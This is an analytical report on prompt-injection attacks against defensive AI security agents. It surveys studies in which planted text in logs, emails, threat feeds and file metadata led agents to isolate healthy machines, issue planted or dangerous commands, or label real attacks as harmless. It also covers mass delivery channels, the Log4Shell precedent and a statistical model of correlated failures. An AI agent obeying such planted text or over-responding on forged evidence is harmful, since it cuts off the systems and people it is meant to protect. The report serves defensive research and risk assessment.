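Some targets have the same name everywhere. In one of Addington's hypothetical cases, an agent mistakes a Microsoft update server for a malicious one and blocks it, which stops updates across the whole company. Addington describes this as a spontaneous error, but forged evidence could encourage the same mistake. Popular cloud services are also possible targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that 42% of Fortune 500 companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, a monitoring service. An accusation against either would be relevant to a large share of big companies at once. The disadvantage for the attacker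 is that a capable model can probably recognize these names and has reason to doubt that the service itself is hostile.

Other targets have the same role everywhere but a different name or address in each organization. Almost every network has a gateway and some kind of DNS server, and many companies have a domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network. An outsider often doesn't know these machines' names, but the text could describe the role and leave each agent to find the machine that fits.

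The agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested showed a mild form of this behaviour when they added the server's version to the attacker's diagnosis, but choosing a machine to isolate is a much bigger step. The search could also work against the attacker, because its results would show the agent that the machine it is about to isolate is the gateway. Nguyen's system blocked its gateway anyway, but one case is weak evidence of how often agents would make that mistake.

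A text written for every organization's agent may also be less convincing to each one. Pasquini and colleagues adapted their texts to each application and thought it "very unlikely that a non-tailored payload would succeed". An attacker could reuse some tailored details, such as the name of a popular web server, against every company that uses that server. None of the studies described here reports trying the same text on several organizations' agents.

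The supporting evidence is harder to reuse across targets than the wording. Pasquini and colleagues' attack relied on real errors that matched the attacker's explanation, so the attacker had to provoke errors at every target, although their tool did this automatically. An attacker can send an email accusing a gateway of spreading malware, but the email can't add matching traffic to the gateway's records. An agent that checks those records before acting would find nothing to support the accusation unless the attacker had also created suspicious traffic there.

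## How often do defensive agents fall for it in tests?

An agent's susceptibility to a text is the probability that it takes the harmful action after reading the text. Published tests report attack success rates from zero to more than 80%, depending on the model, the wording of the text and the agent's instructions. Most measured whether an agent obeyed a planted command or overlooked a real attack. Few tests recorded actions against something harmless, and the most detailed of these can't separate the attacker's influence from the agent's ordinary mistakes.

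### Wrong containment

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, built a simulator in which an agent responds to an ongoing break-in. A simulated attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to other machines, reaches the company's data and tries to send it out. The agent normally has 15 steps. At each step it can search the logs, open an email or alert, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account or submit its report. Barnes scored containment only on what the agent did, so a good report couldn't make up for isolating the wrong machine.

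Four models handled 40 incidents each:

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but about three in ten of their actions were against harmless targets. Depending on the model, only 38% to 54% of containment actions came after the agent had fetched trustworthy evidence about the target.

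Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest error rate in the table mainly because it acted in fewer incidents. It took a wrong action in 72% of the incidents in which it contained anything, about the same as DeepSeek (70%) and Gemini 3 (77%).

Every incident included text planted to mislead the agent, and Barnes ran no comparison without it, so the wrong actions can't all be attributed to the attacker. Barnes separately counted successful injections, in which the agent made a tool call using a detail from the planted text, such as a domain name that appeared nowhere else. Injections written to fit the incident succeeded in 15% to 25% of episodes, depending on the model. Crude commands succeeded in 0% to 7%, and complex or multilingual texts in 0% to 10%.

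These rates are too low to explain most of the errors. For GPT-5.2, they add up to at most 32% of incidents, while 82.5% of its incidents had a wrong containment. By the same calculation, more than half of the incidents with a wrong containment had no counted injection for each of the four models. The agents seem to have acted too readily even when they weren't following the attacker's text.

The count of injections is rough, though. Barnes's definition would include an agent that only searched the logs for the planted domain, perhaps to check whether the text was true. It could also miss an agent that isolated the payroll server because planted text persuaded it to, since that server's name appears in ordinary logs too. Missing such cases is the more serious problem here, because an attacker who wants an over-response will usually name something real.

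There are other reasons to treat these results with caution. Forty incidents is a small sample, so Sonnet's 45% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 60%. Barnes describes an evaluation set with 20 incidents at this difficulty but reports results on 40. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Without results from human analysts for comparison, it is hard to judge how bad these error rates are.

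A newer test produced far fewer mistakes. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, connected a small open model to a working SIEM and staged three attacks. The 54 resulting alerts led the agent to propose 41 actions:

- In the first attack, somebody guessed passwords. The agent proposed 36 blocks, all against the right address, and one alert with planted text didn't change that.
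- In the second, the attacker ran a program that gave remote control of the machine. The agent proposed stopping a program, which was the right response, but named the wrong target.
- In the third, the attacker misused a valid account. The agent should have disabled the account, but instead proposed four times to block the attacker's address.

The system proposed 41 actions, all of which required human approval, and carried out none of them. Five were wrong in some way, though four of those were misplaced blocks that would still have hit the attacker.

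These incidents were simple, and the attacker's address was clearly visible. Koutidis and colleagues attribute the four misplaced blocks to a drift towards the most prominent item in the log. That tendency was harmless here, but an attacker can often influence which item is most prominent. One attacker goal the researchers list is to make the agent act against a harmless machine, which they call a self-inflicted denial of service. They give no figure for how often this works.

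### Planted commands

The evidence is much better on whether agents obey commands in logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. Shah wrote 32 logs, error reports and similar records that each contained a command, often presented as the official fix for the fault. Eight models read each record five times under three sets of instructions. The test system intercepted the agents' commands, so none ran.

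The table shows the results when the instructions allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. The last column comes from ten harmless records, which also described realistic errors.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after reading a harmless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
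| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The last column shows results without an attacker, a comparison that OpenSec lacks. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attacker as with one. Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, so it was fully resistant by the usual measure. But it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with planted text and in none of the 50 trials without it. The attacker's text seems to have changed the agent's behavior even though the agent never obeyed it. The comparison is imperfect because the trials without planted text used different documents and Shah identified dangerous commands with unvalidated text patterns.

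Recognizing an attack didn't reliably prevent a bad action. Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 72% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro spotted a suspicious web address in one planted command, removed the address, and issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Smaller models may not recognize the attack at all. Without extra protection, the one that Koutidis and colleagues used flagged only 25% of 200 hostile log entries. Most of those entries contained requests from standard collections of chatbot attacks, so the test measured whether the model could spot text that didn't belong in a log, not whether it would obey it.

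Whether GPT-4o obeyed a text depended heavily on its wording. It refused one obvious override in all five trials, but in all five it obeyed another text that cited a made-up company procedure. GPT-4o's average of 52.5% therefore combines texts that work nearly always with texts that work nearly never, and an attacker who can send only one would choose from the first group. This also means that Shah's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat five readings of one text as independent results.

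The agent's instructions mattered just as much. When Shah told the agents to report findings without carrying out fixes, Llama 3.3 still issued the planted command in 30% of trials, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 53.8% to 1.9% and every other model stayed below 1%. A security team can't give that instruction to an agent it wants to respond on its own.

Shah's agents had tools that accepted any command, whereas many products are more restricted. The planted commands were meant to gain access, steal data, create resources or change settings. None was meant to cut off a healthy machine, so the results show how readily agents follow commands planted in a log, but not how readily they would take excessive defensive action.

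### Suppression and stalls

Pandey and Bhujang measured only suppression, and only on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. They combined four kinds of planted text with four levels of defence and three tasks, and ran each of the 48 combinations on 120 malicious log entries they generated themselves. Claims of authority and imitations of the prompt's layout, both described earlier, were the most effective.

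It is easier here than in OpenSec to tell how many of the errors the attacker caused. Plain orders and fake encoded text never got the model to label an entry harmless, so its ordinary error rate was probably close to zero, and the claim of authority accounts for nearly all of the 68% that the model mislabelled.

| Defence | Claimed authority: entries labelled harmless | Imitated layout: corrupted summaries |
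|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Tags and a warning that the contents are untrusted | 15% | 75% |
| Tags, warning and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% |
| Tags, warning and a fixed set of possible answers | 33% | 38% |

Adding a second defence to the tags helped with summaries but not with labels. Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers raised the success rate of attacks that claimed authority from 15% to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to the restriction coming too late, after the model has read the false claim. Averaged over all tasks and texts, the best defence reduced the attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%.

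In the third task, the model recommended a response, and up to 39% of its recommendations were to do nothing about a real attack. Pandey and Bhujang planted text only in malicious entries. For this task, they counted the text as successful only when the model advised against acting, so a recommendation to block the wrong machine would not have counted.

They also built a simple program, based on earlier research into prompt injection, to imitate a model's responses. It predicted that plain orders would get 92% of malicious entries labelled harmless, but the real figure was zero, so susceptibility figures can go out of date quickly.

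Stalls get less attention than suppression, partly because many tests count a refusal as a success. Reco, a security vendor, compared two Anthropic models with nearly identical safety scores. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty response in 61% of the attack tests, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1%, usually explaining why it was refusing instead. Reco tested general business agents, but in a SOC each empty response would be a stall.

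### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a generation old. Their successors fall for attacks much less often in tests, but those tests cover coding, office work and computer use rather than security operations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from those contests. The attacker tries to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as deleting data or transferring money. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on many models.

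| Model | Attack success, 1 attempt | Attack success, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |

The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The first column is more relevant to an attacker who sends one text once to each of many organizations. But it averages all the attacks, so the best single text may do considerably better. The contest attackers also weren't targeting Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them.

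PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives higher figures and covers newer models. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in the real world. Over five attempts, the attack success rate was 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are between two and four percentage points, so the order of the most resistant models is uncertain. At the other end of the ranking, attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded 91.4% of the time.

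Anthropic is reporting on its own product and PromptArmor sells AI security, so both have an interest in the results. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 4.8% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark and 10.0% over five attempts on PromptArmor's. PromptArmor says that older benchmarks rely on attack methods that no longer work on the best models, which would explain at least part of the gap.

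How often an attack works can depend more on the setting than on the benchmark. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In Shah's cloud logs, the same model issued the planted command in 8.8% of trials. Results in one setting did not predict those in another, so a low rate in coding or office work is limited evidence about a SOC.

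Rates may be higher in a SOC, partly because the harmful action looks normal there. Isolating machines is part of the agent's job, so false evidence against the wrong machine fits its task, much as Pasquini and colleagues' false diagnoses did. But newer models may be better at noticing inconsistent evidence, an ability neither benchmark was designed to measure.

Safety filters may also affect which model answers. In about half of Gray Swan's coding runs, Anthropic's filters for dangerous content stopped Fable 5.1 from answering, and the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic found no loss of resistance to attacks when this happened. A SOC agent reads material from real attacks all day, which might trigger the filters often, so a company that pays for the newest model might often get the older one.

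### The shortage of over-response measurements

The next table shows what counted as a failure in each experiment. It includes the three studies from the previous section that tested agents that could propose or take actions.

| Study | The agent's task | What counted as a failure | Rate of over-response caused by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes | Contain an intrusion | Wrong containment; using details from planted text | Not separated from ordinary mistakes |
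| Shah | Repair cloud faults | Issuing a planted or dangerous command | Not measured |
| Pandey and Bhujang | Label, summarize, recommend | Hiding or playing down an attack | Not measured |
| Koutidis and colleagues | Detect planted text; propose responses | Missed text; wrong action or target | Not measured |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Repair IT faults | Proposing the attacker's repair | Not measured |
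| Addington | Respond to incidents | Destructive or incorrect action | 22%, mixed with other obeyed orders |
| Nguyen | Control a firewall | Any hijacked decision | One clear case in eight scenarios |

Addington's and Nguyen's results are the only direct figures, and both studies are too small to show how often an attacker would succeed against the products companies use.

The shortage comes partly from how researchers define a successful attack. Most injection tests check whether the agent followed a planted instruction, which a program can easily verify. An agent that isolates the login server because of forged evidence hasn't followed any instruction, so such a test would record it as safe. Measuring over-response requires a simulated organization where the researcher knows which machines are healthy and which ones the others depend on.

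Barnes's simulator already has much of this, and its code is public. A researcher could run each incident three times: without planted text, with harmless text, and with a false accusation of the same length against an essential server. The difference between the runs would measure the attacker's effect. The score would also need to reflect how much depends on each machine, because it currently counts isolating a spare laptop and isolating the login server equally, as one wrong containment.

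None of these studies sent one input to many separately configured agents. Shah came closest by sending the same 32 texts to eight models under three sets of instructions, but every agent had the same tools and read the same surrounding data. Real organizations also differ in their logs, their notes on earlier incidents, and the actions they let an agent take. Anthropic's system card gives the example of one email that, sent to a thousand inboxes, compromises every agent that summarizes it. That would require a text that works every time. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the average attack on Fable 5.1 worked about once in a thousand attempts, while the best texts in Shah's test worked on some older models in every trial.

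## How can one text reach many organizations at once?

Sending one text to thousands of organizations costs an attacker very little. Getting the text into the agents' prompts intact is harder, and getting the agents to read it at about the same time is harder still. The table compares five channels, with rough estimates of their cost and speed.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Cost per extra victim | When an agent reads it | Trust in the source | What the text must survive |
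|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web requests, which servers log | Anyone online | Almost nothing | Within minutes if the request raises an alert, otherwise perhaps never | Low | Field limits, conversion by the SIEM, rules that close routine alerts |
| Bulk email | Anyone who can send mail | Almost nothing until filters recognize the message | After a filter or an employee flags it | Low | Spam filters |
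| Threat-intelligence feed | The publisher and its contributors, plus any attacker they quote | Nothing after publication | Minutes to a day | High | Editors, fixed formats |
| Public package registry | Anyone with an account | Nothing after publication, but each victim must install the package | During installation or a later investigation | Medium | Removal by the registry |
| File metadata, through a shared scanning service | Anyone who can upload a file | Nothing after the upload | When an agent looks up the file | Medium | The service's choice of which details to pass on |

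The channels that are easiest for an attacker to write to are mostly the least trusted. Feeds can be both easy to write to and trusted, because their publishers copy words that attackers wrote.

### Reaching the logs

Attackers can easily find web servers to send a text to. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024) attributes over a third of all internet-wide scanning traffic to ZMap, a free program that made it much easier to scan every address in IPv4, the internet's older address system. *XMap* (2025) describes another free scanner that can cover that many addresses, about 4.3 billion, in under 45 minutes.

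A basic scan only checks whether anything responds, so it puts no text in a web server's log. To do that, the attacker has to send a full request to each server that responds. This takes longer, but each extra victim adds only a little traffic. Pandey and Bhujang call this a "zero-cost delivery channel" because defenders' systems log such requests by design.

Scanning by address misses many websites, though. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, points out that hundreds of servers can share one address and may answer only requests that include the right host name. An attacker who wants to reach particular companies therefore needs a list of their host names.

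Attackers can reach many organizations more directly through monitoring services. Tenet, the startup behind Ghostjacking, found more than 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog, according to SecurityWeek. Companies use these keys in the public part of their websites, and anyone who copies one can plant a false "urgent diagnostic" alert for the company's AI agent to read.

### Surviving the journey to the model

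LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three demonstrations by its SpiderLabs research team. In each, a model acting as a SOC assistant summarized log entries, one of which contained an instruction to change certain details without mentioning the change.

| Log | Field containing the instruction | Error in the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | User agent or page address | Wrong address for the attacker |
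| SSH, a remote login service | Attempted username | Wrong address for the attacker |
| Windows failed logins | Username and domain name | Blamed a payroll workstation for the attacker's login attempt |

The correct details were in the same log entries, in fields the attacker couldn't write to, but the model's output contained the attacker's version instead. So an agent may still be misled when it reads a reliable field next to an unreliable one. The Windows demonstration came closest to causing an over-response, because the summary also included advice to check the workstation's address for signs of a compromise, but the model had no means of isolating the workstation.

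The researcher expected the Windows username field to be too short, since the documentation gave a limit of 20 characters. But when he entered 120 characters each for the username and the domain name, all 240 appeared in the log. He told Microsoft in case it had overlooked this. In a 2026 follow-up, LevelBlue reported that Microsoft didn't consider the issue serious enough for immediate servicing. That response is understandable if the issue is only the length of a field, since web server logs accept long text anyway, but it is little evidence of whether Microsoft considers the wider problem serious.

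These demonstrations show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it works. LevelBlue, which sells SOC services, showed one successful response for each field, didn't name the models, and used a short prompt with no warning about untrusted data. The Windows case is less useful for a mass attack because companies usually block outsiders from the login service it used.

Real SIEMs often alter log entries before storing them. Pandey and Bhujang note that they may truncate text or convert it to a standard format, which could help or hurt an attack. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, describes a process that extracts a setting from a configuration file, converts it to a number and deletes the original text. That would remove an attacker's sentence, but a SOC can't convert a user agent or a page address to a number without losing evidence.

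Putting the text in a structured format doesn't necessarily help either. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) tested agents that examine computers after a break-in and receive their data as JSON, a format that marks where each value begins and ends. Planted text that imitated those marks still influenced the agents. In one demonstration, an agent called Microsoft Edge's update task suspicious and invented reasons. Edge comes with Windows, so the same false accusation would be plausible at many companies.

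That demonstration required the attacker to control a machine the agent was examining. In another, Nakajima placed the text in a web server's replies, and the agent read it while gathering information about suspicious connections. An attacker could use this method to serve the same text to every agent that looks up the server.

The most relevant study is *Poisoning the SOC*, which Seymour of Salesforce presented at DEF CON 34 in August 2026. Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive processing by a real company's SIEM and tested whether text in each one could steer the agents that read it. The published abstract says some everyday log fields can carry an attack, but it doesn't name them or give success rates.

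At the same conference, Wilson, of Microsoft, described in *The Weight of Evidence* changing a triage agent's evidence one piece at a time. Wilson found that one attacker-controlled field could change the agent's verdict while its reasoning remained coherent. The abstract doesn't give a success rate either, and it describes silently closed alerts as more urgent than unnecessary escalations.

### Log4Shell as a precedent

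In December 2021, text in logs triggered a flaw in software around the world within days. The flaw, called Log4Shell, was in Log4j, a free logging library that developers had built into thousands of programs. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* that Log4j searched each log message for expressions to replace with other information, such as a system setting. One type of expression made Log4j contact a server named in the message and, in vulnerable configurations, run code from it. Log4j treated trusted and untrusted text alike, so an attacker could take over a machine just by getting it to log a web request containing such an expression.

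The flaw became public on December 9. Cloudflare's *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure* reports the first attempt to exploit it nine minutes later. ITPro's *Log4Shell* reports that the security company Check Point counted 40,000 attempts in the first 12 hours and 830,000 after three days. Two days after that, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government report. Some of this traffic came from researchers looking for vulnerable machines, and defenders had trouble telling the researchers from attackers.

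The text didn't have to trigger the flaw on the first machine that received it. Cisco Talos (2021) noticed a delay between the mass scans and the connections that vulnerable systems made back to the attackers. Talos suggested that log collectors and SIEMs were triggering the flaw as they processed the text, perhaps even when the original target wasn't vulnerable. Defensive agents also read logs at this later stage.

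The text may have crossed from one company to another. An attacker who sent it to Cloudflare's documentation site received a lookup from a Google address. Cloudflare suspected that the text had reached Google through the site's analytics software.

Log4Shell is therefore good evidence that outsiders can get text into logs and SIEMs on a huge scale, but weaker evidence that the same text would do harm everywhere. The Cyber Safety Review Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. Sophos explains that attackers had to exploit the flaw differently depending on the application. According to The Record, this took so much work that mass attacks usually came only after someone published working code for a particular product. Attackers who target defensive AI agents may also have to adapt their text to each product. However, they would have less to do once the text worked, because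 an agent that isolates the wrong server does the damage itself.

The scans also arrived at different times. Hiesgen reports that the first ones reached sensors in the United States at 23:00 UTC on December 9 and sensors in Europe 16 hours later. These scans came from a mix of attackers and researchers, and one determined attacker could probably have been faster.

A bigger difference is that Log4j processed the text as soon as it logged it, whereas an agent has to read the text first and may then ignore it.

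Log4j was also unusually hard to repair, because nobody had a list of the programs that contained it. Singh and colleagues monitored 209 internet addresses in India that hosted no services, and were still studying attempts to exploit Log4j there in October 2025, nearly four years after the flaw was disclosed. A company that hosts a language model can at least change it for all its customers at once.

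### Email, packages and files

Attackers also tried putting Log4Shell exploits in the headers, subject lines and bodies of emails, but Cisco Talos saw no widespread email campaign. Email may work better against defensive agents, because some, such as Microsoft's triage agent, are built to read suspicious messages. A message too clumsy to fool an employee could still reach the agent when the employee reports it.

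Spam filters are the main obstacle, because a large mail provider that recognizes one copy of a message can block identical copies for all its customers. Rewording each copy helps an attacker evade the filter but requires finding many texts that work instead of one.

Public package registries, from which developers download shared code, are a slower route because someone at each company has to install the package. Attackers have got round this with malicious packages that spread themselves. Maher (2026), in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, mentions such a campaign on npm, a registry for JavaScript code. The packages had valid provenance, which therefore doesn't show that a package is safe. Shah notes that a malicious package can also plant text in its output, which an agent may read when investigating a fault.

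Files can carry text in their metadata, such as the title or author. Cisco Talos found Log4Shell text in the metadata of JPEG images and Office documents. Shared scanning services could pass such text on, much as VirusTotal helped spread false detections in the 2010 experiment. How much reaches an agent depends on which details the service extracts and which the agent requests.

### Poisoned threat intelligence

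One of the two ways an attacker can abuse a threat-intelligence feed is to get a harmless address onto a list of hostile ones. This doesn't require tricking a language model. VPN Gate's developers, for example, put innocent addresses in a list that China's firewall copied.

Harmless addresses can also get onto lists by accident. In December 2016, the US government published addresses that it linked to Russian hackers. Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, raised an alarm about a laptop that had connected to one of them. An employee had only been checking a Yahoo email account, but the first news reports described a Russian attack on the electricity grid. Agents that isolate any machine that connects to a listed address would have cut off the laptop, along with machines at every other organization whose staff used that address.

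The other way is to write a false report. For *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write fake descriptions of threats. Cybersecurity professionals were about as likely to believe the fakes as real descriptions. When the researchers added fakes to a database that security tools could query, the database returned wrong answers. Current models write far better than GPT-2, so a convincing fake is now much easier to produce.

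The attacker may not need access to a feed. Ming, a research scientist at Salesforce, warns of "well poisoning", which means publishing false but authoritative-sounding pages for agents to find when they search the web. Text aimed at AI systems is already spreading on public pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google found 32% more malicious examples of such text in February 2026 than in November 2025. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

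Defensive AI agents could act on a false report quickly. *Beyond the Chatbot* (Smith and Sharma, 2026) describes a group of AI agents at Salesforce that can use a threat-intelligence report to search for a threat, contain it and set up new detection rules in under ten minutes. Human analysts work alongside the agents, but they have little time to check whether the report is true.

#### How one agent could pass hostile text to others

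Publishers of threat intelligence often have to copy attackers' text exactly, because a company can't search its logs for a suspicious user agent or file name if the report misspells it.

OffSeq's *Finding Signal in the Noise* is a harmless example. Someone running a honeypot, a decoy server that attracts attackers, collected about 8 million log entries. They noticed a distinctive name that a scanner had sent in the user agent field and published a diary about it. OffSeq's AI-written threat entry then repeated the name in its published description of the threat.

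A hostile text could follow the same path:

1. An attacker sends the text to one company in a field that its SIEM keeps.
2. The company's agent quotes the field in an incident report.
3. The company shares the report with a feed or an industry group.
4. Other companies' agents read the report and give the text more weight because it comes from a trusted source.

The attacker would need to send the text only once. OffSeq's entry shows text being copied, and in Tenet's attack on Sentry, one agent accepted a false repair because another agent had recommended it. It is uncertain whether a text could pass through every step and still cause harm. Many feeds accept only fixed types of data, such as addresses and file fingerprints, and a human editor might notice an instruction in the middle of a user-agent string. An agent might also paraphrase the text, which could remove the attack or turn it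 into the agent's own recommendation, making it harder to recognize as hostile.

### Delivery at once, action at different times

A text can reach thousands of companies within an hour but take days to affect their agents, depending on what makes each agent start reading.

Agents that respond to alerts are the fastest, and an attacker can speed them up by putting the text in a request that looks like an attack. But simple rules may close the alert before an agent reads it. Elastic recommends closing familiar false alarms with ordinary database queries and using the language model only for ambiguous cases. Internet-wide scanning causes some of the most familiar alerts, so sending a text everywhere may make agents less likely to read it.

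Agents that run on a schedule would spread the harm over time. If each one ran once a day at a random hour, only about 4% would read the text in any given hour. More would read it in the same hour if many companies left their agents on the same default schedule.

Other agents read their inputs only when somebody asks. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that the planted entries stay in the log until a user asks the agent to review and fix errors, which might happen the same day or never. The wording of the request can also affect whether the attack works. In Nakajima's tests, the same type of planted text got the model Qwen3-235B to hide a malicious task in all 50 runs when the analyst asked for a concise evaluation, but never when the analyst asked for an answer in a fixed format.

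These delays give the first victims time to warn everyone else. A warning sent a day later could still protect many of the agents that read text only when asked, but it would be too late for most of those that respond to alerts. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 did its damage before the company could withdraw it. The warning should also describe the hostile text without quoting it, because other companies' agents may read the warning too.

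## How does a shared input change the odds of many failures at once?

Suppose 1,000 organizations each use a defensive agent, and on any given day each agent has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful error, such as isolating a healthy server. (The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, not estimates.) The group then averages one error a day. If the errors are independent, about 37% of days pass without any, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in ten million, or roughly once in 25,000 years.

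Now suppose an attacker sends one text to all 1,000 organizations. Agents at 40% of them read it, which makes 400. Of those 400 organizations, 30% let the agent act on its own, which leaves 120. If susceptibility is 20%, about 24 agents take the harmful action:

1,000 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 24

This would be hard to notice in yearly statistics. One such attack a year raises the total from about 365 harmful errors to about 389, or 7%, but 24 of them happen together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar point about financial firms that run many agents on one model. Each agent can look acceptable by itself while the group exceeds the losses the firm can tolerate.

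### About 24 every time, or sometimes all 120

A susceptibility of 20% can describe very different situations. If the 120 agents differ in many small ways, each may have an independent 20% chance of failing when it reads the text. An attack then causes 24 failures on average, and between 16 and 32 in about 95% of cases.

But if all 120 agents use the same model and instructions and see the same surrounding data, a text may fool either all of them or none. A 20% susceptibility then means that one text in five causes 120 failures and the rest cause none, which still averages 24 failures per text.

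Real agents are probably somewhere in between. The middle row of the table assumes five products with 24 customers each. All customers of the same product get the same result, but the products respond independently.

| How alike the 120 agents are | Correlation between two agents | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that none fail | Chance that 60 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent responds independently | 0 | 4.4 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
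| Five products, each with 24 identical agents | 0.19 on average | 21.5 | 33% | 6% |
| All agents are identical | 1 | 48 | 80% | 20% |

The standard deviation measures how far the total typically is from its average. It is the square root of the variance, which depends on the number of agents *m*, their susceptibility *s*, and the correlation *r* between the failures of two agents:

variance = *m* × *s* × (1 − *s*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

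The formula comes from scoring each agent 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each of the *m* scores has variance *s*(1 − *s*). The variance of their sum is the total of these variances plus a covariance for each ordered pair of different agents. There are *m*(*m* − 1) such pairs, each with covariance *r* × *s*(1 − *s*).

With 120 agents, the variance in the number of failures is 19.2 if the agents are independent and 2,304 if they are identical. A correlation of only 0.05, which would be hard to notice in any one pair, makes the variance about seven times as large as it would be if the agents were independent.

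Adding more organizations doesn't eliminate the risk of many failures at once when their agents share a few products. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation of the share that fails drops from 3.7 percentage points with 120 agents to 0.4 with 12,000. If they instead rely on five products of equal size, it stays at about 18 points however many customers those products have. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated financial markets, also predicts that correlated risk persists as the number of agents grows, but its experiments didn't test this.

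The difference matters to anyone who has to help many victims at once. An insurer can budget for 24 claims per attack, but if the agents are identical, it needs enough money to pay 120. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* therefore treats correlation across firms separately from correlation inside one firm.

### Why separately built programs fail together

Agents built by different companies may not fail independently. Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently in critical systems such as flight controls. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of the versions. If each version fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together only once in a million uses.

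Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic even if the teams never communicate. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task, and let *d* be the proportion of them that would fail on a given input. This is the input's difficulty. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability *d*². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

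chance that both fail = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be just the first term. The variance can't be negative, so they fail together more often than that unless every input is equally hard. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Suppose 0.1% of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. A typical program then fails on 0.05% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 4 million. In this example they fail together on one in 4,000, which is 1,000 times as often.

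That factor comes from making the hard inputs so rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a less extreme example with five inputs, where the factor is about 110. The effect can be much smaller in real programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested programs written by AI agents and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

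Building programs separately can still help a lot. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The results clearly showed that the versions did not fail independently, but systems that followed the majority of three versions were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

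The same reasoning applies to defensive agents if the input is an attacker's text and its difficulty is the proportion of agents it fools. The correlation *r* in the earlier formula is then the variance of this difficulty divided by *s*(1 − *s*). GPT-4o's results in Shah's tests suggest that real texts vary in difficulty.

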